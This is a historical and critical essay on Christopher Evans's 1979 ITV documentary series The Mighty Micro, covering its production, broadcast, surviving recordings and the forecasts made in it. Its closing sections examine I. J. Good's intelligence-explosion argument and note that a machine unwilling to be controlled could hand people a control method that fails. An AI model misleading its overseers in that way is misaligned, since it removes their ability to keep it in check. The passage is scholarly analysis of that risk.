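# The Mighty Micro: Christopher Evans's 1979 ITV television series on the computer revolution

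## How the series was made and broadcast

*The Mighty Micro* was a six-part television documentary about the computer revolution. ITV, Britain's commercial network, showed it on Mondays from 29 October to 3 December 1979. Associated Television (ATV), the ITV company for the English Midlands, produced it. Christopher Evans, a psychologist and computer scientist, wrote and presented it, based on his book of the same name. It opened with the claim that the silicon chip would change western society as drastically as the industrial revolution had. Evans died of cancer on 10 October 1979, aged 48, nineteen days before the first programme went out.

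Evans came to computers through psychology, which he studied at University College London before writing a doctoral thesis at Reading on how the eye perceives patterns. In 1964 he joined the National Physical Laboratory, a government research centre at Teddington in west London. He began there with sight and hearing and went on to run the sections for speech recognition and "man-computer interaction", according to Holliday's *His Closest Friend* (2016), a profile written with help from Evans's widow. In the mid-1970s he learned much of the computer's history first-hand by recording interviews with around twenty early computer scientists for the Science Museum in London. He also conducted interviews for BBC radio and was scientific adviser to *The Tomorrow People*, the science-fiction series that ITV ran from 1973 to 1979. Edward Newman, a colleague at the laboratory whom Holliday quotes,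 thought Evans could make any idea he knew about "clear, and interesting to virtually anyone".

### The chip and the book

Every computer has a central processor, which takes instructions from memory one after another and carries them out, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, storing the result or jumping to a different instruction. The processor is built from many electrical switches. In the first electronic computers each switch was a valve, a glass tube that ran hot and burned out. The transistor, a small solid switch, replaced the valve during the 1950s, and in the 1960s manufacturers learned to form many transistors on one sliver of silicon, called a chip. A microprocessor is a complete central processor on a single chip. The American firm Intel put one on sale in 1971.

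Once a factory has the design for a microprocessor, each further chip costs very little, so the price of a processor fell from that of a large machine to that of a component. The same chip can also run a cash register, a machine tool or a toy, depending on the program its user supplies. A chip might therefore be worth buying for work that had never justified the price of a computer.

By 1978 this had become a public question in Britain, centred on jobs. The BBC's science series *Horizon* devoted a film to the chip that year, and trade unions were trying to work out how the chip would affect their members. The Conservative government that took office in May 1979 wanted "quick wins", according to *The Computer Literacy Project 1980*, the BBC's history of its 1980s computing campaign. "Micro" and "chip" were everyday words by then, though few people had used a computer.

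Evans's book came out in this climate, published in London by Gollancz in 1979 and in the United States as *The Micro Millennium*. Dunham (2017), a reader who was a psychology student at the time, lists its four main forecasts for the year 2000 in his retrospective, *The Mighty Micro*. Print would be virtually obsolete, computers would have begun to supplant schools and teachers, coins and banknotes would almost have vanished, and artificial intelligence would have made dramatic advances. Evans's one reservation was about the pace, which he thought might be faster, or slower by a decade or so. He also made many smaller predictions, from self-driving cars to a wristwatch that monitors the heart. *The Mighty Micro (1980 Edition)*, the Centre for Computing History's entry for the revised paperback, highlights a twenty-hour working week, retirement at fifty, and a whole library in the space of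 one book. Because Dunham does not separate the book from the series, his list is good evidence of what Evans believed but not of what he told viewers.

### Production

Ngā Taonga's *The Mighty Micro*, the New Zealand national archive's catalogue entry for the first programme, has the fullest list of the people who made the series. It credits Evans as writer and presenter, Lawrence Moore as producer and director, Jane Carter as researcher and Julie Stoner as production assistant. Gerry Pinches was the cameraman, Barry Pritchard and Ted Ryan recorded the sound, and Glen Cardno edited the film. Alastair McMurdo made the graphics, and Sean Byrne and Dave Lawson provided the music.

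In the first programme, William Johnson played Charles Babbage, the Victorian mathematician who designed mechanical computers, Jack Eden played a millionaire and John Vyvyan a chauffeur. The programme therefore mixed acted scenes with Evans's presentation, and the Ngā Taonga entry also mentions archive footage of historical events. The credits for a photographer and a film editor suggest that it was shot at least partly on film. The credits cover only one of the six programmes, and the team may have changed from week to week, although Video Detective, an online database of films and television, names Moore as producer of the whole series.

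It is unclear how ATV came to commission the series. No known source names the executive who approved it or gives the budget, filming dates or locations. Holliday writes that ATV turned the book into a series and that it was filmed not long before Evans died. Dunham describes the programmes as the future as seen in 1978, but does not explain why that year. An industrial dispute provides the best clue to the timing.

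### The strike and Evans's death

In the summer of 1979 ITV's staff were in a pay dispute with their employers. According to a chronology on the Coronation Street Wiki, which is compiled by fans of the ITV soap opera, staff at ITN, the network's news company, walked out on 9 August. By the next day every ITV region except Channel Television had gone off the air. Channel Television, which served the Channel Islands, had its own agreement with the unions, who recognised that even a short strike would probably ruin it. Arbitration failed on 14 August. Management then threatened to lock out anyone who had not returned to work by 23 August, and the technicians' union, the ACTT, refused to negotiate further.

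On 1 October, in the eighth week of the dispute, Conservative Central Office (1979) wrote a letter about the prospects for a television interview with the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. It reported that staff in most workplaces had rejected the employers' latest offer by two to one, and that there was "no chance whatever" of London Weekend Television being back on the air for the coming Sunday. Management raised its offer on 22 October. ITV returned at 5.45pm on Wednesday 24 October (TV Cream, *Welcome home to ITV, 24th October 1979*), and the first programme of *The Mighty Micro* followed on Monday 29 October.

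Evans died while the strike was still on. If ATV's crews had also stopped work, Moore could not have filmed him with a company crew after about 10 August, and most of Evans's work for the cameras must date from before then. Evans died shortly after the book was published, so ATV had probably committed itself to the series before publication. This is an inference from the dates, and a production diary or contract could overturn it.

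Accounts differ on how much remained to be done when Evans died. D'Addario (2013), who had watched the series online, writes in the blog post *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway* that Evans was ill with cancer during the filming and died before the series was complete, so Moore and his guests "handle the finale". Holliday calls the series posthumous without mentioning anything unfinished, and Dunham writes only that Evans died three weeks before the broadcast.

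The three accounts are easy to reconcile, since a series can be largely filmed before its presenter's death and still lack its last part. The cast list in Video Detective also supports D'Addario's version, because it lists Moore as appearing on screen to introduce, alongside four outside guests. Most likely, Evans had finished his work on the first five programmes and Moore made the sixth without him. Moore had time to do so even after the strike, as ITV returned nearly six weeks before the final broadcast on 3 December. He may equally have recorded it before August, if Evans was already too ill to take part. Whether Evans left a script or a plan for it is unknown.

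Moore told viewers of Evans's death in a postscript to the first programme. Video Detective lists his contribution as a tribute to Christopher Evans. The *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies* later published a memorial issue for Evans, and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave a lecture in his memory at the Royal Institution in London.

### Titles, dates and time slot

Two online databases, Video Detective and TheTVDB, give identical titles and dates for the six programmes. Their agreement is weak evidence on its own, because such databases often copy from one another or from a common source. But the Ngā Taonga entry also has the same title for the first programme, and D'Addario uses the same titles for the fourth and sixth.

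Off-air recordings, which are copies made from the broadcast itself, provide evidence for the dates. London's Screen Archives' *The Mighty Micro Part 1* catalogues a cassette dated 29 October, and its *The Mighty Micro Part 3 and 4* catalogues one dated 12 and 19 November. Two other cassettes in the same collection are dated 26 November and 3 December.

| Programme | Title | Date (1979) | Support outside the databases |
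|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Coming of the Microprocessor | 29 October | Title and date |
| 2 | Of Machines and Memory | 5 November | None |
| 3 | The Political Revolution | 12 November | Date |
| 4 | The Introverted Society | 19 November | Title and date |
| 5 | The Intelligent Machine | 26 November | Date |
| 6 | All Our Tomorrows | 3 December | Title and date |

The evidence is weakest for the second programme. Its date is fairly secure because it fills the only gap in a weekly run, but its title appears only in the databases. A page from *TV Times*, ITV's listings magazine, would settle the title, but neither that nor a newspaper listing has been found. *The Times* is of limited use because it was in the middle of an industrial dispute that stopped it from publishing for nearly a year.

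Because of the same gap, it is not known what time of day the programmes were shown or whether the whole country saw them at the same time. ITV was a federation of regional companies, and each could move a shared programme to a different hour or day. The cassettes in London suggest that the city, where ATV did not hold the franchise, received the series on the Mondays in the table, although the catalogue does not record where the recordings were made.

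In the online discussion *40th anniversary of the ITV strike*, JKDerry and james-2001 (2019) looked at the listings for Thursday 25 October, in the first days after the strike, and found that the regions apparently differed only in their local news magazines and late-night programmes. If ITV was still running that way on the Monday, an early or mid-evening slot would have given the series a national audience, while a late slot would have put it in the part of the schedule that varied by region.

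The series was broadcast in the weeks after the ITV strike ended. According to TV Cream, the schedules in that period were a mix of repeats, imports and stockpiled episodes of the game show *3-2-1* while the companies restarted production. New British programmes were scarce, so a documentary series that was already largely finished would have been useful to schedulers. It is unclear whether ATV had always intended to begin on 29 October or had planned an earlier start that the strike prevented.

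The programmes' exact length is uncertain. TheTVDB gives 25 minutes for each, about what a half-hour ITV slot left after advertisements, while Ngā Taonga gives 28 minutes for its copy of the first. Moore's postscript might account for the extra three minutes, if that copy includes it, but the 25-minute figure may simply be a standard one entered for all six.

### Surviving copies

The cassettes in London's Screen Archives are the closest thing to a record of the series as viewers received it. No entry for the second programme has turned up. London's Screen Archives' *The Mighty Micro* describes the cassette of 26 November as "Part V", which matches the table, but a separate entry gives the same label to the cassette of 3 December, the date of the sixth programme. The simplest explanation is that someone misnumbered the later tape and that it holds "All Our Tomorrows". It could also be a second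 copy of the fifth programme with the wrong date, and the only way to find out is to play it. The archive does not currently offer any of these recordings for viewing online.

Ngā Taonga holds its copy of the first programme for private viewing only. Its catalogue does not record how a Midlands documentary reached New Zealand. The obvious guess is that it was sold to a broadcaster there.

Most people who have seen the series this century have watched it online. D'Addario embedded all six programmes in a December 2013 post, a couple of years after watching the series, and Dunham linked to online copies in 2017. These copies are the only complete set that has been publicly available, and later writers have relied on them to describe what Evans said on screen. It is not clear whether ATV's master tapes still exist.

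## The first four programmes: chips, memory, politics and life at home

No transcript of the series has turned up, so the evidence for what Evans told viewers comes from one archive summary and from people who watched the programmes. The Ngā Taonga catalogue summarises the first programme in a few lines. D'Addario describes the series as a whole and links only one item from the first four programmes, an electronic book, to a particular week. The historian Christopher Olewicz, in *The Lost Hope of 'The Mighty Micro'*, writes that the first five programmes demonstrated emerging practical uses of computers, but does not list them. None of these accounts reports a date that Evans gave for a forecast on screen, though the forecasts in his book extended to the year 2000.

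### Programme 1: The Coming of the Microprocessor

The first programme was largely a history. It covered numbers and counting, the "philosophical origins" of computing and the mechanical machines that came before electronics, and then the move from valves to transistors and chips. D'Addario mentions Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician who built an adding machine in the 1640s. Each of its wheels stood for one digit, and when a wheel turned past nine, a lever pushed the next wheel on by one, so a clerk did not have to do the carrying in his head.

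Charles Babbage, a character in the programme's acted scenes, went much further. In the 1830s he designed the Analytical Engine, which would have read its instructions from punched cards, done arithmetic in one part (the "mill"), kept numbers in another (the "store") and chosen its next step according to the last result. A modern computer works in essentially the same way, but Babbage never completed the machine. The catalogue does not name the philosophers, but George Boole is a likely candidate. In 1854 he turned logic into an algebra with two values, which a switch can represent by being on or off.

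If the basic design already existed in the 1830s, then the lack of a good part to build computers from had held them back, and the price was what was new in 1979.

The whole series depends on the idea that smaller transistors make computers faster and cheaper. According to the Ngā Taonga summary, the transistor could shrink and fit on a chip, which made computers faster and cheaper to produce. The summary leaves out the reason. A transistor switches when enough electric charge has collected on one part of it. A smaller transistor needs less charge, so it switches sooner and uses less power, and its signal has less distance to travel to the next transistor.

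Cost falls because a factory prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, and processing the disc costs roughly the same however small the circuits are. Suppose a disc costs £100 and yields 100 chips at £1 each. If engineers halve the length and width of the circuit, the same disc yields about 400 chips at 25p each. Alternatively, the maker can keep the chip the same size and put four times as many transistors on it.

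Evans wrote in the book that if cars had improved as fast as computers over the same period, a Rolls-Royce would cost £1.35 and do three million miles to the gallon. The first programme's cast includes a millionaire and a chauffeur, so ATV may well have acted out this well-known comparison, although no source confirms it.

### The comparison with the Industrial Revolution

D'Addario reports that the series called the coming period the "Second Industrial Revolution". The book explains the comparison most clearly, and Reason's *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, Jack Shafer's review of the American edition, summarises the argument. The steam engine was a portable and economical source of mechanical power that amplified human muscle. Evans expected the microprocessor, a portable and very cheap source of computing, to amplify the brain in the same way.

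This is a good argument that the effects could be broad. Almost every trade uses muscle and some calculation or control, so a cheap substitute for either can spread through the whole economy. The parallel is looser on how growth happens. UnHerd (2019) describes the Industrial Revolution as a shift from muscle, wind and water to coal and later oil, which were a new supply of energy. A chip supplies no energy and can only make better use of the energy, labour and machinery that a country already has.

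The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also gives little support to the speed of change Evans expected. According to Dunham, whose summary combines the book and the series, Evans expected more change by 2000 than in the previous two centuries together. The Industrial Revolution was an enormous break with the past, but it took generations to transform people's lives. Before it, according to the Economics Observatory, trend growth of more than 0.25 per cent a year was rare or impossible, and at that rate an economy takes about 280 years to double.

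Evans therefore needed a separate reason for the pace, and the falling price of chips was the obvious one. It fit Shafer's examples of electronic watches and calculators, which had displaced mechanical ones within about ten years. A watchmaker that ignores the chip loses customers to competitors that use it, but schools and parliaments face much less pressure of that kind, and several of Evans's largest forecasts were about them.

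### Programme 2: Of Machines and Memory

No archive summary or viewer's account describes the second programme separately, although D'Addario's post included a copy of it with the other five. If Olewicz is right about the first five programmes, it included some practical demonstrations. Its title suggests that it dealt with how computers store information, and Evans, a psychologist, may also have compared this with human memory.

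The book forecast that in 2001 a whole library would fit in the space of one book, according to the Centre for Computing History's *The Mighty Micro (1st Edition)*, a catalogue entry for the hardback. A rough calculation, not Evans's own, suggests this was a sensible extrapolation. A common memory chip in 1979 held 16,384 binary digits, enough for 2,048 letters, or about a page of a novel. A book of 100,000 words has around 600,000 letters and spaces, so it would have filled about 300 chips, which take up roughly as much room as the book.

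To fit 10,000 books into that space, each chip would have to hold 10,000 times as much. Manufacturers were then quadrupling the capacity of memory chips about every three years, and at that pace a 10,000-fold increase would take twenty years, until 1999. By 2001 an ordinary laptop could hold the text of such a library, although on a magnetic disc rather than on chips.

Some of the book's less obvious forecasts also depend on cheap storage. The back cover of the 1981 American paperback, which Gizmodo's *The Micro Millennium (1979)* reproduces, promised a pocket-sized diagnostic aid containing all the information a doctor needed. Dunham lists a decline in the influence of the professions among Evans's predictions. This is probably connected to storage because doctors and lawyers owe part of their standing to knowledge that other people cannot easily look up. It is unknown whether Evans discussed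 any of this in the second programme.

### Programme 3: The Political Revolution

The evidence for the third programme is almost as thin. London's Screen Archives holds a recording but doesn't describe its contents, and neither D'Addario nor Dunham says which of Evans's political ideas appeared in it. The Centre for Computing History's entry for the book describes computer technology shaking political systems "to their foundations". Dunham gives two examples, regular electronic referendums and the fall of communism, but these may come only from the book.

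The case for electronic referendums is presumably that they would cost less. Paper referendums need polling stations and people to count the votes, so governments hold few of them. If every home had a terminal, an extra vote would cost very little. But somebody would still have to choose the question, and a government has no reason to ask one if it dislikes the likely answer. Britain has held only two nationwide referendums since 1979, both on paper.

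Dunham does give Evans's reason for expecting communism to collapse, which was that people in underprivileged societies would become sharply aware of how much less they had than others. That depends on information crossing borders and on discontent being strong enough to bring down a government. Communist governments did fall across eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, well inside Evans's time limit. Whether the microprocessor had much to do with it is much less clear, since radio and television could already show people how their neighbours lived. China's Communist Party stayed in power as computers became common there.

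The forecast about war would also fit this programme, although D'Addario does not say which programme it appeared in. According to him, the series suggested that powerful technology would make war unappealing. He thinks this naive, and points out that the inventor Nikola Tesla made the same mistake at the end of the nineteenth century.

The inference holds only if better technology makes war more damaging for the side that starts it and leaders recognise this beforehand. Nuclear weapons arguably meet the first condition, but microprocessors often do the reverse. Shafer's review mentions that they already controlled cruise missiles, which let an attacker strike a distant target without risking a pilot. Cheap guidance reduces what an attacker stands to lose, so the argument is weakest for microprocessors, the subject of the series.

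### Programme 4: The Introverted Society

The fourth programme showed an electronic book. D'Addario calls it a "stunning prototype" of what people now recognise as Amazon's Kindle e-reader. He does not say who made it or whether it worked, so it could have been a mock-up. The device fits the forecast in Evans's book that print would be virtually obsolete by 2000, since a reader who owns one can get more books without paper, printing or physical delivery.

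The device took much longer to arrive than that reasoning suggests. Macmillan's *Convergence*, a textbook chapter on books in the digital age, describes portable readers that RCA and Sony brought out in the 1990s. Critics found them too heavy, too expensive or too difficult to read. Few titles were available, and those cost little less than hardbacks. The Kindle followed in 2007, with room for more than two hundred books and a display that was easy on the eyes. Evans was right about what the chip could do, but by the 1990s the obstacles were mostly the screen and the publishers' prices, which did not improve as fast as chips did.

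Evans most likely discussed shopping and working from home in "The Introverted Society", as the title suggests people turning inwards to their homes. D'Addario confirms that the series covered both subjects but does not say in which programme. Dunham adds that Evans expected less travel and emptier cities as a result, and that he thought electronic communication would come through "the family television set". That was a reasonable guess in 1979, when the Post Office was launching Prestel, which sent pages of text down the telephone line to adapted televisions. D'Addario notes that the series anticipated many uses of the internet without explicitly discussing it.

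The case for home working is that much office work consists of handling information, which is cheaper to move than the worker. This proved technically sound, but home working also depends on employers, who may want staff in the building for reasons unrelated to that cost. Olewicz, writing as Britain came out of the Covid-19 pandemic, describes home working as a realistic prospect for millions of office workers and complains that ministers were pressing them to go back to the office. He says the pandemic accelerated a trend that was already forty years old.

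It is unclear whether this programme or the second covered teaching by computer. Dunham's post has a picture of Evans, probably a still from the series, with the caption that he "talks about educational software". D'Addario was struck by how much the programmes emphasised education, and thought it a pity that schools still had not taken advantage of games as a way of learning. According to Dunham, Evans imagined computers instructing pupils one at a time. A cheap computer can give each child an exercise and mark it at once. To replace a teacher, it would also have to keep a reluctant child working, which cheaper chips do not guarantee.

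### Electronic money and the end of theft

D'Addario also reports a prediction in the series that theft would end once paper money disappeared, but he does not say which programme it came from or quote Evans's words. The reasoning seems to be that cash carries no record of its owner, so a thief can spend a stolen banknote as easily as the person who earned it. An electronic payment records who paid whom, so a thief could not hide the money.

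The first premise, that physical money would almost vanish, has largely held for larger sums. Dunham writes that nearly all significant financial transactions are now electronic, although people still use notes and coins. But the prediction that theft would end depends on two other premises. One is that thieves want only cash, although they also steal cars and jewellery. The other is that nobody can move electronic money without its owner's consent.

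The second of these fails because a computer checks a password or a card, and a thief can obtain either. He can also trick the owner into making the payment. The record then shows where the money first went, but this helps the police only if they can trace it before someone moves it on. Criminals could also attack the system itself. In a 1994 *Wired* article, now in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, the journalist Steven Levy imagined hackers forging electronic money with a "desktop mint".

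If Evans meant only the robbery of cash, his case was stronger. Many British workers still received their wages in cash in 1979, and a firm that pays by bank transfer has no cash wages to steal.

### The argument that no country can opt out

Evans did not think that any of this was optional. D'Addario quotes him as saying that countries that "lag back will become steadily less competitive", just as those that missed the Industrial Revolution "remain locked in medieval standards of living". The argument has three premises:

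1. Microprocessors make the countries that adopt them more productive.
2. A country that does not adopt them will therefore lose ground to those that do.
3. A country that loses ground in this way stays poor, as the countries that missed the Industrial Revolution did.

The conclusion is that no country can afford to abstain, however disruptive the change.

The first premise is plausible, but adopting computers does not guarantee the result. Britain adopted them widely, yet the Economics Observatory points out that British output per worker has grown slowly since about 2008, and more slowly than in comparable economies.

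The second premise has good historical support. In a chapter for the *Handbook of Cliometrics*, the economic historian Stephen Broadberry argues that Britain's relative decline after 1870 happened because barriers to competition slowed its response to new technology. Evans feared something similar would happen again. But although Britain lost its lead, it still became much richer over the following century.

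The argument goes wrong at its third premise. Taken literally, "medieval standards of living" is less of an exaggeration than it sounds, because medieval England was fairly prosperous for its time. According to UnHerd, England in the late fifteenth century was about as rich as India and China still were in the 1990s. But neither country was "locked" at that level, since both industrialised late and have grown far richer, partly by using technology that other countries had developed first.

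The poorest countries pose a different problem for Evans. University of Wrocław's *Text for class 3* (2022), an economic-history reading, puts material consumption in parts of sub-Saharan Africa below the pre-industrial norm. The text attributes this poverty to a Malthusian trap, in which extra output feeds a larger population until living standards fall back to subsistence. Modern medicine deepens the trap by letting people survive on less. The text argues that Malawi and Tanzania would be better off materially if they had never had contact with the industrial world. That is a strong claim and concerns only consumption, but if it is even partly right, these countries, which already had aircraft, petrol and computers, did not become poor by refusing technology.

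Evans's argument may appeal partly because it treats a country like a firm. Shafer sums up the book's message for industry as "compete by using microprocessors, or fold", which was about right for a maker of mechanical watches. But a country cannot fold when one of its industries fails. The workers and buildings remain, and what happens next depends on whether they are put to another use.

The argument still supports a more modest conclusion, that a rich trading country that refused the microprocessor would probably fall behind its rivals. That was enough for Evans's practical purpose. Olewicz writes that Evans feared Britain would be left behind unless it acted immediately to educate the public.

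A Conservative Political Centre pamphlet, published in May 1979 and reprinted in Computer Weekly's *Cashing in on the Chips*, had reached a similar view by a different route. It dismissed the threat to jobs as a "non-problem", arguing that automation had always created more jobs than it destroyed and that Britain's real difficulty was that people seemed to have lost the ability to learn new skills. The pamphlet sold out and needed an immediate reprint, five months before Evans's series was broadcast.

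## Intelligent machines and the final programme

### Programme 5: The Intelligent Machine

Going by its title, the fifth programme dealt with artificial intelligence, the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them. Nobody who has written about the series describes this programme, so it is unknown how Evans defined intelligence for viewers or which machines he showed them. Olewicz reports that the first five programmes generally included demonstrations, so this one probably did too. Evans had worked on speech recognition and could easily have found something to demonstrate.

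D'Addario remembers the series anticipating robots "ending drudgery but causing unease about employment". The description would suit the fifth programme, but it could equally come from the sixth, in which two of the guests discussed the same subject.

Evans's book is a better guide to what he believed, though not to what he said on screen. In it he defined intelligence, roughly, as a system's ability to adjust to a changing world. By that definition, intelligence comes in degrees, and even a thermostat has a little. The definition also allows an insect, a person and a computer to be compared without first deciding whether the computer is conscious.

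According to Dunham, Evans also expected ultra-intelligent machines, with powers far greater than our own, to exist "eventually". Dunham gives no date for this forecast, unlike the one about advances in artificial intelligence by 2000. He thinks Evans overestimated the pace of change, above all in artificial intelligence.

The falling price of chips made most of Evans's forecasts plausible, but it did less to support his forecast of intelligent machines. A digital watch needs a cheap processor and a program that engineers already know how to write. In 1979 nobody knew how to write a program for general intelligence.

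It is uncertain whether Evans spoke of ultra-intelligent machines on television. Dunham's list of forecasts doesn't settle the question because it mixes the book with the series. D'Addario does not mention them. Viewers tend to remember predictions of machines far cleverer than people, but his post is short, so he may have left this one out. The best hint that Evans did discuss them is that I. J. Good, the mathematician who coined the term, appeared in the series a week later. This is weak evidence, because Video Detective credits Good only as a former cryptologist at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. If Evans did raise the subject, no account records what he told viewers to do about it.

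### Programme 6: All Our Tomorrows

Much more of the final programme survives in print, because Olewicz quotes from it at length. Moore introduced it in Evans's place, and interviews with four guests carried it:

- Barrie Sherman was director of research at the Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs, a white-collar trade union.
- Tom Stonier was the founding professor of Science and Society at Bradford University.
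- Good, known as Jack, had worked on the German Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park.
- James Martin was an expert on databases and telecommunications, and a businessman.

Olewicz disagrees with the cast list on two points. He places Stonier at Huddersfield Polytechnic, but Bradford is almost certainly right, because Video Detective lists both the university and the name of his chair. Olewicz also dates a quotation from Martin to 1981, but later in the same article he dates Martin's views to 1979 and says Martin was 46 at the time. Martin turned 46 in October 1979, a few weeks before the broadcast, so 1981 must be a mistake.

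Olewicz chose the quotations for an article about working from home, and several have gaps. They are good evidence of what the guests said, but much weaker evidence that the guests left a subject out.

### Sherman on sharing the work

Sherman started by observing that when someone asks British people what they are, they say a joiner, a carpenter or a milkman, rather than "a man, five foot six, and a chrysanthemum grower". Someone who loses a job therefore loses an identity as well as a wage, and Sherman thought the psychological penalty was very large. If he was right, more generous unemployment benefit would repair only part of the damage, and people's attachment to work would also have to change.

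He expected people to work less, and he wanted to measure the reduction in trips to work rather than hours. People would go in for two or three days a week and have weekends of up to five days. The extracts do not give his reason for counting trips, but a simple calculation supports it. Someone who works sixteen hours a week makes two journeys if they work two long days, and five if they work just over three hours a day from Monday to Friday. Working two days also leaves more whole days free.

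Sherman did not think shorter weeks would come about on their own. Suppose a firm employs 100 people for 40 hours a week, and new machines halve the labour it needs. It can dismiss 50 of them or keep all 100 for 20 hours each. Output is the same either way, so apart from the cost of the machines, the firm has as much money to share out as before. If it cuts pay along with hours, its workers keep their jobs but become poor. If it maintains their pay, its owners gain little from the machines. That is why Sherman's proposal included "redistributing the fruits of this technology" as well as reducing the work.

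The alternative, in his view, was to keep Britain's social, economic and political institutions as they were and add the technology. He warned that this would bring mass unemployment, misery and fear, and that "you will have to run society at bayonet point". He wanted negotiation instead, and humane treatment of anyone still out of work.

Sherman told viewers that there was "no other way", but he left out the jobs created when cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things. The Conservative pamphlet of May 1979 had relied on this argument when it dismissed the threat to jobs. It is reasonable to expect such jobs over decades, but that is little help to a 50-year-old joiner whose trade has gone.

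Dunham objects to Evans's forecast of a twenty-hour week for a different reason. Some people would take a second job to pay for a better house or private schooling. Everyone else would then fall behind unless they did the same, and the extra wealth would disappear into spending, inflation and house prices. The only remedy he sees is to ration work or wealth, which would be unpopular. This is a serious problem for Sherman, because a union can negotiate shorter hours with an employer but cannot stop its members from competing for the same houses.

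### Stonier on where the jobs would go

Stonier predicted that within thirty years no more than 10 per cent of the labour force would be producing material goods. The other 90 per cent would work in services, mostly in jobs that "relate people to people", such as education, health care and social services.

He reached this conclusion by extending a historical pattern. Most economic activity went into food in the agrarian era and into manufactured goods in the mechanical era. Machines had let fewer people meet the old need and freed the rest to meet a new one. He expected robots to do the same for manufacturing, and the next need to be "psychic". He thought the result would be a much more humanistic society.

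Stonier's number was a good forecast for Britain. Manufacturing employed roughly a quarter of British workers in 1979 and less than a tenth by 2009, although the total would exceed his limit if construction counted as material production. His explanation was weaker, because robots caused only part of the decline. Britain also came to import many goods that it had once made, so some of the factory work had moved to other countries.

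Stonier also expected the worry about paying for society's physical needs to disappear very rapidly. Services such as nursing could still be hard to pay for. If a factory can make a car with a tenth of the labour, cars become cheap, but a nurse still needs an hour to give an hour's care. Her wages have to keep up with those in other jobs or she will leave, so care becomes more expensive relative to cars. The American economist William Baumol had described this effect in the 1960s. The richer country Stonier expected could afford more nurses, but its people would have to agree to spend a growing share of their income on them, often through taxes.

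That is close to Sherman's question of who gets the gains. Stonier seems to have seen the gap himself, because he ended by saying the difficulty was knowing how to get "from here to there".

### Martin on distance and control

Martin was concerned with where people worked. He seems to have spoken from Manhattan, since he referred to the skyscrapers "here" and to the millions converging on the island every day in "those awful trains". He had once lived fifty miles out and travelled for an hour and a half each way. Over a year of about 230 working days, that comes to 690 hours, or nearly 29 full days.

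He asked what people in the big insurance companies did when they arrived. They used telephones and typewriters, talked to each other and held meetings. All of this was communication, so in his view they could do it from a village a hundred miles away if the village had a good enough link.

Martin imagined people walking or cycling to an office in their village with a satellite antenna on its roof or some other high-capacity link. Olewicz presents this as a prediction of working from home, but Martin's workers would have shared an office. That made sense in 1979, when such a link would have cost far too much for one household. It would also have spared clerical workers some of the isolation of working alone. Martin did want to bring education into the home, and thought it could be "superlative".

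He was much less confident about the longer term. He said the world had embarked on a "wild adventure" and that "in a sense nobody is in control". He thought people could sensibly speculate only about the next ten or fifteen years. According to Olewicz, the series ended with Martin wondering what life would be like when his three-year-old daughter reached his age. He believed people already had the means to build her a much better world.

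Those two thoughts are compatible, because each company or government controls its own decision but nobody chooses the overall result. A company buys computers because its rivals have them, and a government encourages it for fear of falling behind other countries. Evans described the same pressure when he argued that no country could opt out, though he used it as a reason to hurry.

### Good's argument of 1965

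Good had been thinking about intelligent machines for more than twenty years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1988. ITV interviewed him in the middle of that range.

A few years later, Good (1965) made his best-known argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultra-intelligent machine would be better at it than any human engineer and could design a machine better than itself. The new machine could do the same, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence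 explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultra-intelligent machine would then be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his argument does not prove it, although an article in Gizmodo calls it "a simple and elegant proof". The early steps are sound. If people managed to build the first machine, a much better designer should be able to improve on it. But an explosion also requires the improvements to stay reasonably large. Suppose the second machine is 50 per cent more capable than the first, the third is 25 per cent more capable than the second, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. The process could go on for ever without producing a machine more than about 2.4 times as capable as the first.

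His worry about control would apply even if the first ultra-intelligent machine never managed to design a successor. By definition, that machine would be far more intelligent than anyone, so people would still have to live with something cleverer than they were.

Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would produce an ultra-intelligent one. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

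Good estimated that simulating all the neurons, or nerve cells, of a human brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, and he doubted that anybody would pay. If cheaper electronics cut the price of a neuron to one cent, the same brain would cost a hundred million dollars. The falling microprocessor prices that Evans described therefore addressed one of Good's main obstacles. They did not address how to connect the neurons, which Good hoped the machine would largely work out for itself by learning from reward and punishment, as a child does. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultra-intelligent machine before the end of the century.

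He was unsure whether this would be a good thing. He opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, yet a few pages later he says that its value would be enormous but "the sign is uncertain", and that the human race might become redundant. His condition about docility is also harder to meet than it sounds. People are supposed to learn how to control the machine by asking it, so it must be willing to help before they can make it help. An unwilling machine could give them a method that did not work.

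Good had put the problem more directly in the 1959 lecture, saying that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. The important thing, he said, was to give them the aim of serving people. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) suggested that somebody should start an association to deal with the dangers.

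### What Good told ITV viewers

Good spoke much more mildly on television. He said robots might eventually do all the manual work and "even all the uninteresting clerical work", reducing the average person's work to an hour a week. He thought this would be very pleasant if people knew how to use their leisure, but also dangerous, because they might not use it wisely. He also said that "we don't know whether … humans are dispensable".

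The robots in this passage are far less capable than the machine Good defined in 1965. They do the dull jobs and leave the interesting ones, presumably including the design of robots, to people. The extract doesn't mention machines designing better machines, an intelligence explosion, or the need for docility. Good may have discussed these ideas elsewhere in the programme, since Olewicz was looking for quotations about work.

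Only the word "dispensable" recalls the paper, where he had written "redundant". "Dispensable" could mean that the economy would no longer need human workers, or that machines would be able to do without people altogether, which is much closer to his fear of extermination. The quotation omits the text just before the word, so the extract doesn't make clear which he meant.

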